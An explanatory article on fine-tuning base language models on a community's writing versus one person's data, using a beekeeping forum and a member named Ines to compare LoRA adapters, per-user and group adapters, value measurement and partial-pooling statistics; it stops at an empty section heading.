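# Fine-tuning a base language model on a community's writing instead of one person's data

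## Base models, community data and personal data

Fine-tuning a language model on a community's writing means taking a model that already handles language in general and training it further on one group's text and votes, so that its answers come closer to what that group values. The group might be a forum, a professional association or a congregation. A person can use the same techniques to train a model on her own messages, notes and posts, so that it answers more as she would. Both approaches respond to the fact that most commercial assistants use the same defaults for everyone.

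Suppose a forum of 1,000 beekeepers wants its own model to answer newcomers' questions. Its members have argued for years about whether to treat hives with synthetic chemicals, whether to import queens from abroad and how much honey a keeper should take before winter. The forum has community data, which is text and votes from many members, and training on it yields a community model. One member, Ines, wants a model of herself that drafts her replies and takes the positions she would take. She has personal data, which is one person's text, messages and choices, and training on it yields a personal model.

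### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers feed it the opening of a document, such as a news article, a program or a forum thread, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This happens over trillions of tokens. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple exercise teaches a model so much. A model needs the procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs some representation of the people in a forum discussion, including their goals and writing styles, to continue the discussion.

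A model at this stage is a base model, which *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes as "a next-token predictor over a broad distribution of text". Because that text is so varied, a base model will probably continue a post about mites in the tone of its first lines, whether angry or cautious. Given only a question, it may produce an answer or a second question from another newcomer, because forum pages often run that way. Developers can get a crude assistant out of a base model by putting sample conversations before the user's request, and Marks and colleagues cite early work that used fourteen of them. Some base models can't interpret the chat format. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given prompts in that format.

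Post-training is all the training after this initial stage, and it usually has two parts, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues describe in *Value Drifts* (2025). First, developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Then they train it on preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked, so that it gives the kind of answer people preferred. The result is a chat model. Standard post-training computes the error only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words as context, so it trains the model to write only the assistant's side of the dialogue.

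Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that speaker inside three open chat models. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, averaged the network's internal activity for each character, and computed the main direction along which the characters differed. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end and reviewers and consultants were at the other, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' extreme. Nearly the same direction appeared in the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, so post-training seems to select and refine a character from material already learned in pre-training. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own workings, pushed the models away from the default, so a chat model's single manner, though strong, is not fixed.

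A post-trained model also adapts less to the way the user writes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures how far models move towards a user's informal English. Post-training reduced that movement in every open model line compared, and movement towards African American English ended near zero in every model.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured a related loss. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and computed how much probability each model assigned to the participants' responses. Base models assigned more than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but within Qwen the gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation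 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The experiments cover tasks such as word recognition and reasoning, so the result bears only indirectly on values. Still, it gives the beekeepers a reason to consider starting from a base model, because a chat model's responses are already somewhat less like people's.

Further training can also move a model back. Researchers fine-tuned Centaur on human responses from an earlier version of the same collection, and it predicted people better on tasks outside its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Describing the person in the prompt had much less effect. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, the fit changed by no more than about 0.02 in either direction. A prompt full of Ines's own posts would carry more information than these details, so this result does not rule out prompting.

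### Open weights, fine-tuning and adapters

The beekeepers can do this training themselves only if they have access to a model's weights. Anyone may download, run and further train an open-weight model, while the developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once a model's weights are released, they can't be recalled. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* treats this as a danger, since others can retrain the model to get past its safeguards, but it also benefits the forum because no company can later take away the copy it has built on. Some developers release only the chat version of a model, however, and Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes.

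Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The simplest version keeps the pre-training objective but uses text from the forum, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the members' words more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the forum has to store a second complete copy of the model.

An adapter avoids the second copy. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu, Shen and colleagues, introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

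The adapter is small because B and A are each narrow in one dimension, and the size of that dimension is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B holds 4,096 × 8 numbers and A holds 8 × 4,096, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent of the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 3 million weights for a rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is less than 0.04 per cent of the model. At rank 256, the adapter has 0.7 billion weights.

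An adapter's small size limits how much it can learn. In experiments by Thinking Machines, an AI company, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded their capacity. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so models that perform equally well on one test are not necessarily interchangeable.

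The storage figures matter most in choosing between one community model and many personal ones. Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each adapted version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, adapters for all 1,000 beekeepers would take 35 gigabytes on top of the shared model, compared with 350 terabytes for 1,000 full copies. Thinking Machines points out that one server can also keep many adapters in memory and handle requests for several at once.

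### What researchers measure when they measure a value

To say that a model has come to reflect the forum's values, someone has to measure them. Bhatia and colleagues start from the stance, which is the position an answer takes on a question that calls for judgement: support, neutral or oppose. "How many keepers treat their hives with synthetic chemicals?" is a factual question and reveals no stance. "Should keepers treat their hives with synthetic chemicals?" does reveal one. A model's value on a topic is then the average of its stances over many such questions, written as three probabilities:

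value on topic T = average over questions and answers of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

Their own test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They drew the questions from prompts by annotators in 75 countries. The model answers each question five times because its output varies between samples. GPT-4o then assigns each answer a probability for each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.

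The forum could copy the procedure with 50 questions about chemical treatment, which would give 250 answers. If the probabilities averaged 0.55 for support, 0.35 for neutral and 0.10 for oppose, those three numbers would be the model's value on chemical treatment. Models that behave differently can have the same averages. A model that is equally likely to support or oppose treatment on any question would score (0.5, 0, 0.5), and so would one that always supports it on 25 of the questions and always opposes it on the other 25. The first model's score would match a forum that is evenly split, but a newcomer who asked only once would hear one faction's view as if it were settled. A model that scored (0, 1, 0) would always be neutral, which would also poorly represent a forum with 500 people on each side.

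Psychologists widely regard a person's values as drivers of behaviour. If Ines objects to chemical treatment, she may lose hives to mites because of it, defend the choice to her neighbours and feel uneasy on the day she gives in. The model's three numbers only summarise its replies to a particular set of questions, as labelled by a particular classifier. Bhatia and colleagues take stances as evidence of a latent position behind the answers, which is a reasonable working assumption, but they measure only the answers. A model that opposes chemicals in conversation might still order them if it ran a keeper's shopping list. Marks and colleagues also warn that attributing values to a language model itself may be fraught, and they prefer to attribute them to the assistant character that the model produces.

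The definition does suit a community in one respect, because the measurement returns a spread and a thousand people differ in their opinions.

### Everyone, a community or one person

A developer who wants a model to match people's stances has to choose which people. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) distinguishes between matching everyone, matching a community and matching one individual. Each choice rests on a different assumption about how much people agree.

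Most deployed assistants are built for everyone. This works when people want the same things from a model, as they largely do with clear instructions or working code. On contested questions, some people get answers that don't suit them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that a single model "must reconcile conflicting preferences" and that pleasing one group may come at another's expense, though it also argues that extra computation when answering can ease the conflict. Lin and Wei complain that minority norms tend to lose out. A keeper who refuses all chemicals would have this problem if every answer she got assumed that she would treat.

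Fine-tuning on a community's writing only requires agreement within that community. Lin and Wei argue that members of social groups show high consistency in their values, and that pooling their behaviour turns many noisy individual signals into a steadier one. They still expect some disagreement, since one task in their benchmark is to predict how opinion divides within a group. The beekeepers shouldn't be assumed to agree on everything either. People join a forum because of a shared interest, and 1,000 beekeepers may agree about imported queens but disagree bitterly about mites.

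A personal model doesn't require different people to agree, but its training set combines Ines's first posts as a beginner, the ones she wrote in a temper last spring and the opinions she would defend today, as if they all expressed one view. Lin and Wei also object that any one user's data is sparse and that personal models are costly, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* calls a bespoke model for every user "prohibitively expensive". Adapters largely resolve the cost objection for storage, since a thousand people's adapters take up only 35 gigabytes. But somebody would still have to prepare the data and check a thousand separate models, and adapters don't make up for a shortage of text.

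*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) divides audiences differently, into mass, public, small-group and dyadic, and the forum would fall somewhere in the middle of that scale. Personal and community data also overlap, because Ines's posts are already part of the community data. She doesn't have to choose strictly between her own writing and other people's, since an estimate of her views can combine the two in some proportion, which statisticians call partial pooling.

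The forum and Ines now face three questions. Would a model trained on the writing of all 1,000 members represent them, or even Ines alone, better than models trained on one person's posts? Does the training transfer the members' stances, only their vocabulary and tone, or also habits that nobody meant to pass on? And when the members disagree about chemicals, who chooses which position the model takes?

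## What a model can learn from one person's data

Ines's personal model can learn only from text she has kept. For most people that is mainly text messages and email, perhaps with some years of forum and social media posts, which is a small amount by the standards of language models. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected the 100 people with the longest histories in each of seven datasets, which cover text such as product reviews, film tags and tweets. Even for these heavy users, multiplying the average number of items by their average length gives only about 5,000 to 200,000 tokens per person.

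Private archives can be larger. *The Logistics Gap*, by the blogger ashitaorbis, uses several years of exported texts between two people. It keeps about 16,000 messages from each, with median lengths of 12 and 10 words, or very roughly 200,000 words per person. The essayist Gwern Branwen has spent years gathering his own writing in one place. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), he puts his initial corpus at about a gigabyte (around 250 million tokens), including chat logs with more than a million of his replies, and calls it unusually large.

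Little of the writing in such archives is about values. As ashitaorbis observes, people who are close rarely argue by text, because they do it in person or on the phone. Shashidhar's *Longitudinal Persona Modeling* describes training on five years of personal email, chats and posts, and notes that foundational values influence all of this writing but rarely appear in it. Gwern adds that daily life is predictable and soon stops being informative, since people rarely answer strange hypotheticals.

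Ines may have sent 300 messages about borrowing a honey extractor and one about whether keepers should treat for mites. If someone asked her model Bhatia and colleagues' 550 value questions, her writing might be relevant to a few dozen. For the rest, the model would have to extrapolate from it or fall back on the base model's tendencies.

### Attempts to train on one's own writing

ashitaorbis fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, one on each person's messages. Each took about an hour on a consumer graphics card. The blogger then had the two models text each other in five conversations of thirty turns, each with a different opening. Within fifteen turns, all five had turned into arrangements to meet, talk about sleep or plain repetition. An opening about dinner led to a long exchange in which the models kept announcing that they were at the door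 or out by the car. An opening about stress at work became a contest of compliments, with no disagreement from either side.

ashitaorbis concludes that texts contain the logistics of a person and not the person. The set-up probably exaggerates this. When two models talk without a human, each odd reply becomes the prompt for the next, and Gwern notes that ordinary chatbots also drift into strange loops when they talk to themselves. Nor did anyone ask these models a value question. A separate comparison of 50 generated replies with real messages avoids the loop problem, and it is still unflattering. The replies were the right length to within 5 per cent, but the emoji and exclamation marks had disappeared and the vocabulary was 23 per cent less diverse, so even the style came through only in part.

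Edward Donner had similar trouble. According to ashitaorbis, he trained Llama 2 on 240,000 text messages and at first got simulated colleagues who endlessly rescheduled meetings, though he later improved the results by changing the prompts and the data format. Miller (2023), in *Replacing my best friends with an LLM*, was much happier with chat data. Miller trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 488,000 messages from a group chat with five college friends, using one model to play everybody, and reports that it captured their voices and perspectives and learned who was dating whom. The friends lived in different parts of the country, so much of their friendship presumably took place in the chat, whereas ashitaorbis' pair often texted to arrange to meet. Miller's model also learned from six people, which makes it a very small community model.

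Essays contain more opinion than text messages do. *Lydia's Blog Finetuning Project* trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B on one blogger's posts, using 114 examples totalling about 91,000 tokens, for 13 cents. According to the project page, the output matches her tone and phrasing. However, the training error fell from 2.65 to 0.23, which is low enough to suggest that the model had largely memorised its examples. The page also describes no test on questions the posts don't answer.

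Shashidhar had a more varied archive and had trouble modeling beliefs. People express different opinions to different listeners and change their minds over the years, and training on everything in date order didn't capture this. The post gives no model name or measurements.

These are anecdotes about a handful of people, most of whom judged models trained on their own data. None compares the fine-tuned model with one that wasn't fine-tuned but has the same text in its prompt. They do show that the training is now cheap, and they give Ines some reason to care more about which text she uses than about how much she has.

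### One adapter per user

Researchers can do better than this by training models for many people and holding back part of each person's record as a test. Tan and colleagues call their method One PEFT Per User, or OPPU, where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA. They begin with an adapter that learns a task from many other users, such as choosing a tag for a film from its description, and merge it into the model. Then they freeze the result and train a new adapter on one user's history. For Ines, a weight matrix W would become

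W_Ines = W + B_shared A_shared + B_Ines A_Ines

and only the last two matrices would be hers. Each of her past records serves as a training example. The model receives a film's description, and training raises the probability of the tag that she actually chose. Where the records don't fit the task, as with a pile of old tweets, the method falls back on ordinary next-token prediction.

With Llama 2 7B, the personal adapter raised accuracy at film tagging from 47.8 to 60.0 per cent. For news headlines, it barely raised the score for word overlap with the user's real headlines, from 0.186 to 0.191. Tan and colleagues also compared the adapter with retrieval, which searches the user's history for the most relevant records and puts them in the prompt. When they kept only the 100 least relevant records, retrieval performed about as badly as no personalisation, while the adapter did better. This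 is a point in favour of training, because Ines will often face questions that resemble nothing in her archive.

The benefit depends heavily on the length of the user's history. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) describes training personal adapters for 100 film taggers on an iPhone 17 Pro. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points per user. Users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points, while the eight with 100 or more gained 17 and account for about half of the average. In a parallel experiment on a server, an adapter trained on the user's own history added 3.0 points and one trained on somebody else's added 1.0, so about a third of the apparent personal gain may come from extra training of any kind.

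On the other six tasks, the personal adapters changed little, and they slightly lowered the scores for paraphrasing tweets and writing scholarly titles. Four of the six tasks had only about one test question per user, too few to show much about the adapters' effect. The shared stage had a far larger effect. In a separate comparison on film tagging, the untrained model scored 27.8 per cent with four of the user's records in its prompt, while a model with the shared adapter scored 46.8 per cent without any of the user's records.

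Training on the phone would appeal to Ines because her messages would never leave it. Geyko and colleagues trained on a history of 405 product reviews in 1.7 hours, using about half a battery charge, but a history of 987 reviews drained the battery before training finished. The shared stage of training still needs other people's data and a server.

A hundred film-tagging records contain only about 9,500 tokens, far less than most people's email. They are useful because each one is exactly the kind of decision the test covers. Ines may have written twenty times as much but made only five recorded decisions about mites.

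### Imitating style and predicting judgement

A model might learn Ines's style but not her judgement. It could draft a reply in her clipped sentences, with her usual joke about wasps, but recommend a chemical she would never put in a hive. Another model might predict all her decisions but explain them in generic customer-service language.

The seven tasks in these experiments come from LaMP, a standard benchmark for personalisation, and mostly test style and habit. In three of them, the model writes a headline, a title or a reworded tweet, and is scored on how many words match what the user wrote. The other four require a choice, such as a film tag, a news category or which of two papers a researcher cited. Predicting a product rating involves little judgement, because the model receives the user's own review and only has to turn it into a number of stars. None of the tasks covers opinions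 on contested questions.

*Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to that by using surveys of American public opinion. Its models learn from some of a person's answers and predict the rest, with only 20 to 40 answers available per person. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Llama 2 7B, first with a shared adapter and then with a separate OPPU adapter for each respondent. The last column is for GPT-5, which was not fine-tuned but had five of the respondent's most relevant past answers in its prompt.

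| Survey | Shared adapter | With personal adapter | GPT-5 with five past answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender and leadership | 63.9 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Trust in science | 70.5 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| Family and relationships | 57.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Economic inequality | 46.2 | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| General Social Survey | 37.9 | 37.0 | 51.1 |

Personal adapters added between 2.6 and 5.0 points on the first four surveys and nothing on the General Social Survey. Better training of the shared adapter could match some of these modest gains. One shared adapter trained this way reached 77.8 per cent on trust in science with no personal component.

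GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Llama 2, so its column is weak evidence about how prompting compares with training. But Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with only a profile of each respondent, and replacing the profile with the five past answers raised its accuracy by 4 to 12 points. A few of a person's answers therefore do help predict that person's other judgements, at least within the same survey.

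High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned about individuals. Suppose 80 per cent of the beekeepers oppose importing queens. A model that answers "oppose" for everyone will be correct for 800 members without using any information about them as individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models received people's writing and filled in personality questionnaires on their behalf. Most models' answers stayed close to how people score in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only within limits.

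*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) checks for this by correlating the models' answers with the real answers across people, one question at a time. A model that gives everyone the popular answer gets no credit. Detailed personal information helped the models tell people apart, but the correlation remained modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. An earlier study had reported a much higher figure by correlating across questions for each person, which can reward a model simply for giving common answers. More data of the same kind won't necessarily close the gap between a model and the person it imitates. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) considers survey panels with hundreds of answers per person and still describes any digital twin built from them as "a lossy representation".

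### The Guardian Angels proposal

Gwern, who argues for personal models, starts from a similarly low opinion of passively collected data. He proposes "guardian angels", models that each emulate one user's personality, values and preferences and work on that user's behalf. He has founded a startup to pursue the idea, so he is not neutral, but he makes the most complete argument for building a model around one person.

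Gwern objects that each commercial chatbot has a single personality for everyone, chosen by a company whose interests differ from the user's. Ines can also spend an hour correcting one, but her corrections never enter its weights and are gone the next day. Gwern doubts that longer prompts can fix this. In his experience, putting 100,000 tokens of his writing in the context won't make a chatbot write like him, which he blames largely on post-training. A model that acted on Ines's preferences would be easier to trust with her affairs. It might also resist some attacks, such as an instruction to send her passwords to a stranger, because she would have no reason to do that.

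To build one, the developer would choose a model with diverse pre-training and fine-tune it on everything available about Ines. The model would then keep training for as long as she used it, through dynamic evaluation, which applies next-token training to each new message she writes. Mixing in a little general text should keep the model from losing its other abilities. Gwern also expects ordinary fine-tuning to store a statement too narrowly, so that the model fails to recall it when a question uses different words. The system would therefore write paraphrases of her text and commentary on it, and train on those too.

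The system would learn the rest by asking the user questions. Several separately trained copies of the model would evaluate each decision, and the system could act if they agreed. Otherwise, it would ask Ines and train on her reply, ideally so that it never needed to ask the same question again. She would answer many questions in the first weeks and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

This could work with little data if people differ from one another in fairly simple ways. *Guardian Angels* argues that personality and moral values seem to be low-dimensional and to "require perhaps kilobits of information". That estimate seems plausible, since a complete record of one person's stances on 550 questions, with three options each, contains at most 550 × log₂ 3 ≈ 872 bits. The real amount would be smaller, because someone's view on one question usually helps to predict their view on the next.

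The choice of questions then matters a great deal. Suppose Ines treats a hive once a sample of bees has a certain number of mites, somewhere from 1 to 64. Her old messages mostly mention samples with one or two mites, when hardly anyone would treat, so another hundred like them would add nothing. We could find her number in six questions by asking whether she would treat at 32 mites, and then at the middle of whatever range remains. According to Gwern, error generally shrinks exponentially with the amount of data when questions are chosen this way, and only with its square root otherwise. In the square-root case, halving the error takes four times as much text.

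The example assumes that Ines has one number and answers consistently. If her answer depends on the season or on who is asking, six questions will produce a precise figure that is wrong some of the time.

The proposal also includes a moral demand that the user have "freedom from optimization pressure". Nobody should design the model to guide her towards anything that doesn't come from her, whether a company's terms of service or an ideal of social harmony. Gwern accepts that such constraints may have a place in widely deployed systems, but not in a person's own model.

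This is a serious objection to giving Ines the forum's model for her private use. If most members treat their hives and she doesn't, a model trained on the forum will lean towards treatment in every draft it writes for her. Each change would be small, but she might accept enough of them to end up sounding like the majority. A personal model at least has no training signal that rewards leaning towards the forum's majority view. It would still reflect other people's values to some extent, because its answers come from the base model where her own data don't cover a question.

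### What remains untested

Most of the proposal is still a plan. In summer 2026 Gwern was exploring a first prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters trained on his own gigabyte of text, but *Guardian Angels* gives no results from it. He intends to measure how well the model predicts his recent comments, though this test would reward style as well as judgement. He would also test whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish. Only he can judge that, and he argues that there is no other way to evaluate a personal model.

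The claim about kilobits is a conjecture, and Gwern says he is speculating about the resistance to attacks. He has firmer theoretical support for learning from corrections, where existing results limit how much error a learner accumulates if it can keep consulting an expert. But those results assume the expert's answers are correct. Ines may have no settled view on a question she has never considered, and the answer she gives on a busy afternoon would be trained into the weights like any other. Gwern also estimates that continual training more than triples the cost of running a model, before adding the extra copies, and advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

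Some evidence suggests that the personal part is small. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) replaced each user's 4.19-million-parameter adapter with eight adjustable numbers and got better scores on six LaMP tasks, but only after training everything those numbers control on other users' data.

The low-dimensional argument also depends on data about other people. Six questions were enough to find Ines's mite threshold because the questioner already knew that beekeepers differ in their thresholds. Someone has to discover the dimensions on which people vary, and one person's archive can't reveal them. Gwern acknowledges this by making his claim conditional on "an adequate encoding/embedding" and by asking for a lot of data about other people. He wants to train models on thousands of existing psychological tests, some of which may have millions of responses,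 and he calls for survey and interview projects worldwide because most people barely appear in training data. Individual guardian angels could send answers back to these collections under privacy protections. A model trained on the collections could work out which questions best separate one person from another, and Ines would need to answer only those.

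## What pooling a community's data gains and loses

Besides showing which questions to ask Ines, other members' answers are evidence about her view on any matter where the forum mostly agrees, even before she has said anything. This evidence is imperfect because she isn't the average member. Her own statements are direct evidence, but they are few, and each is a noisy measure of what she thinks. A short calculation shows when each source is more accurate and how much combining them improves the estimate.

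### One question, estimated three ways

Each member's considered view on whether keepers should treat their hives with synthetic chemicals can be placed on a numerical scale, with positive numbers for support, negative numbers for opposition and zero for neutral. The forum's average view is μ, and Ines's view is μ + d, where d is her deviation from the average. The members' deviations average zero and have variance t², the average squared deviation. A small t² means that the members largely agree.

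We can't observe Ines's view directly, only the n statements she has written that bear on the question. Each statement equals her view plus an error, because she was joking, tired, or softening her words for a nervous newcomer. We assume these errors are independent, average zero, and have variance s².

A personal estimate is the average of her n statements. Their errors partly cancel, so the expected squared error is s²/n. A community estimate is μ, regardless of what she wrote. It is wrong by d, so its squared error, averaged over all members, is t². We also have to estimate μ, but with one statement from each of 1,000 members, this adds only (t² + s²)/1,000 to the expected squared error.

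Partial pooling takes a weighted mix of the two:

estimate = w × (average of her statements) + (1 − w) × μ

expected squared error = w² s²/n + (1 − w)² t²

The first term is the noise that gets through from her statements. The second comes from pulling her towards the forum. Statisticians call this exchange the bias–variance trade-off: a larger w lets in more noise, and a smaller one adds more pull. The sum is smallest when

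w = n t² / (n t² + s²)

and the error is then t² s² / (n t² + s²), which is below both s²/n and t².

Suppose s² = 1 and t² = 0.05, so that one person's statements vary much more than the members' settled views do.

| Statements from Ines | Her statements alone | Community mean | Partial pooling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
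| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

With five statements, an estimate from Ines's own words alone has four times the error of one that ignores them, and the best mix gives her words a weight of only 0.2. With 100 statements, the estimate from her own words is the more accurate of the two, and the best mix gives them a weight of 0.83. The two simple estimates have equal error at s²/t² = 20 statements, which is more than most people have written about most contested questions.

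The break-even point depends on how much the forum's members agree. If their views on mite treatment had a variance of 1, a single statement from Ines would be as informative as the forum's mean. So the beekeepers could reasonably pool their data on imported queens, where they agree, but would gain little from pooling their data on mite treatment.

All this concerns a model of Ines. The forum's own model, which answers newcomers, is meant to represent the membership, so it should reproduce the differences between members, and they don't count as error. The pooled data is very well suited to that purpose, since one statement from each member is enough to estimate the average to within a squared error of about 0.001.

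The calculation illustrates estimation and does not model a neural network. A fine-tuned model doesn't store a mean for each question or compute w. It learns from text about thousands of subjects, so a remark about queens may shift its answers about mites. Telling t² from s² would also require several statements from each of many members. The formula does predict that, in experiments, the pooled part should contribute more than the personal part when a person's record is short, and the personal part should become more useful as the record grows.

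### A member who disagrees

The errors in the table are averages over members, so the error for any one member can be much larger. Suppose Ines's view is 0.6 away from the forum's mean. If deviations follow a bell curve, about 7 of the 1,000 members are at least that far from the mean.

With five statements, her personal estimate still has an error of 0.20. Partial pooling moves it four-fifths of the way to the mean, which makes it wrong by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average. Squaring that gives 0.23, and the remaining noise brings the total error to 0.24. Pooling therefore makes her estimate worse, but much less so than using the community mean alone, which has an error of 0.36.

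In general, pooling helps a member only if d² is less than 2t² + s²/n. If each member contributes five statements, pooling leaves about 14 of the 1,000 members worse off on a given question. If deviations on 50 questions were independent of one another, about half the members would be worse off on at least one. Real opinions are correlated, so pooling would probably harm fewer members, but each of them on more questions.

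A system can't easily spot such a member either. The average of five statements has a typical error of 0.45, so a reading of 0.6 from Ines could be a real disagreement or a run of bad moods. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which language models given a user's demographic profile may predict the centre of the group instead of the person.

More statements reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. At 100 statements, pooling gives this dissenting Ines an error of 0.017, compared with 0.010 from her words alone. She could also tell the system that she disagrees, which would be more informative than a hundred passing remarks because a considered answer has a much smaller s².

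The forum might also divide into two equal camps on mites, one averaging +1 and the other −1, with a variance of 0.05 within each, as before. The overall mean is then zero, a position almost nobody holds. With five statements from Ines, pooling her data with the whole forum's gives an error of 0.17, barely better than the 0.20 from her statements alone. Pooling her data only with the camp her statements suggest reduces the error to about 0.10, including the 2 per cent of cases in which they suggest the wrong camp. A system that could find the right group for each person would make much more accurate estimates from the same data.

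### Adapters for groups

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PROPER*, built something close to this. They used Llama 2 7B, the LaMP benchmark tasks and the same 100 test users as Tan and colleagues, whose method gives every user a private adapter. The average user has about 48,000 tokens, while the data from everyone else for learning the task has more than a million. The most active tenth of users supply 85 per cent of the text.

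Training begins and ends as in that method, with an adapter that learns the task from other users and, last of all, a private adapter for each test user. In between comes a set of group adapters, together with a router, a small network that decides how much of each group adapter to apply. The router looks at the text of the request and at a list of numbers that it has learned for the user. In simplified form, Ines's weights would be

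W_Ines = W + B_all A_all + Σ ω_g B_g A_g + B_Ines A_Ines

where ω_g is the weight on group g. Each stage learns only what the earlier ones missed, so her private matrices would hold her deviation from people like her, much as d does in the calculation.

In the table, the private-adapter column gives one result for each of the adapter's two placements in the network. The next three columns show the staged method's results as it progresses.

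| Task | Private adapter | Everyone | Plus groups | Plus personal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film tags, % correct | 60.0 / 61.3 | 59.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Citations, % correct | 68.3 / 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.179 / 0.223 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.178 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 0.191 / 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Scholarly titles, word overlap | 0.519 / 0.464 | 0.491 | 0.490 | 0.488 |
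| Tweets, word overlap | 0.539 / 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.543 |

On film tags, the group adapters beat private ones by almost nine points, even before personal adapters were added. The other gains are small, and there are exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method improves every task. The group stage made results on citations slightly worse, and on titles the full method scored lower than the better private adapter on this measure.

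In one of the paper's own checks, film tagging still reached 65.9 per cent with a router that used only the text and no information about the user. So about 6.6 points of the group stage's 10.8-point gain came from having more adapters and matching them to the film, and only the other 4.2 depended on knowing whose tag it was.

The calculation predicts that pooling should help most where people have written least, and a separate test on the 100 least active users fits that. The staged method scored 0.522 on titles for those users, against 0.472 for private adapters, but had no clear advantage among heavy users. The phone experiment by Geyko and colleagues also fits the prediction, for people with more data. On the film-tagging questions, an adapter trained on the user's own history added 12.7 points, while one trained on somebody else's added 1.2. These figures are counted over all the questions,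 so users with many questions have more weight.

Sui and colleagues found that adapters they had trained separately for different users had much in common. They took 32 directions, 0.8 per cent of those available, from one set of users' adapters, and these accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1 per cent. Some of the overlap exists because every adapter learns the same task, since directions drawn from randomly partitioned data also accounted for much of the change, though 14 to 21 percentage points less.

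LINEUP gives each user eight numbers in place of a private adapter. It trains a bank of 32 small shared adapters on other people's data, uses the user's history to make a shortlist from the bank, and selects four of those based on the request. The eight numbers then make a final correction. On film tagging, a single shared adapter scored 47.0 per cent, private adapters 61.9, the bank alone 63.4, and the whole system 64.5.

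When Sui and colleagues drew each user's shortlist at random, the bank's score fell to 49.7. Fitting the eight numbers to the user raised the score by only 0.6 points over a starting guess based on their history. A person's record was therefore very useful here, but mainly for choosing among patterns already learned from other people's data. With a single past record, the method categorised 80.6 per cent of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3 per cent for private adapters.

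Splitting people into groups also has a drawback, because each group has less data than the whole. Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025), in *Personas within Parameters*, sorted 200 film raters into four groups and trained one adapter for each group. When the prompt held a rater's profile and one relevant past rating, the group adapters had a typical error of 1.17 stars. A single adapter for everybody had an error of 1.34 when trained on about 2,100 examples and 1.15 when trained on 5,200. When the prompt held only the profile, the single adapter trained on less data did best. The study did not include private adapters, each trained on one rater's data, for comparison.

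A training procedure or a clustering algorithm formed each of these groups, and none of the tasks involves giving an opinion on a contested matter. The results support pooling as a way to learn people's habits from short records. The beekeepers need to know whether pooling also works for learning values, in groups that people chose to join.

### Real communities and their members

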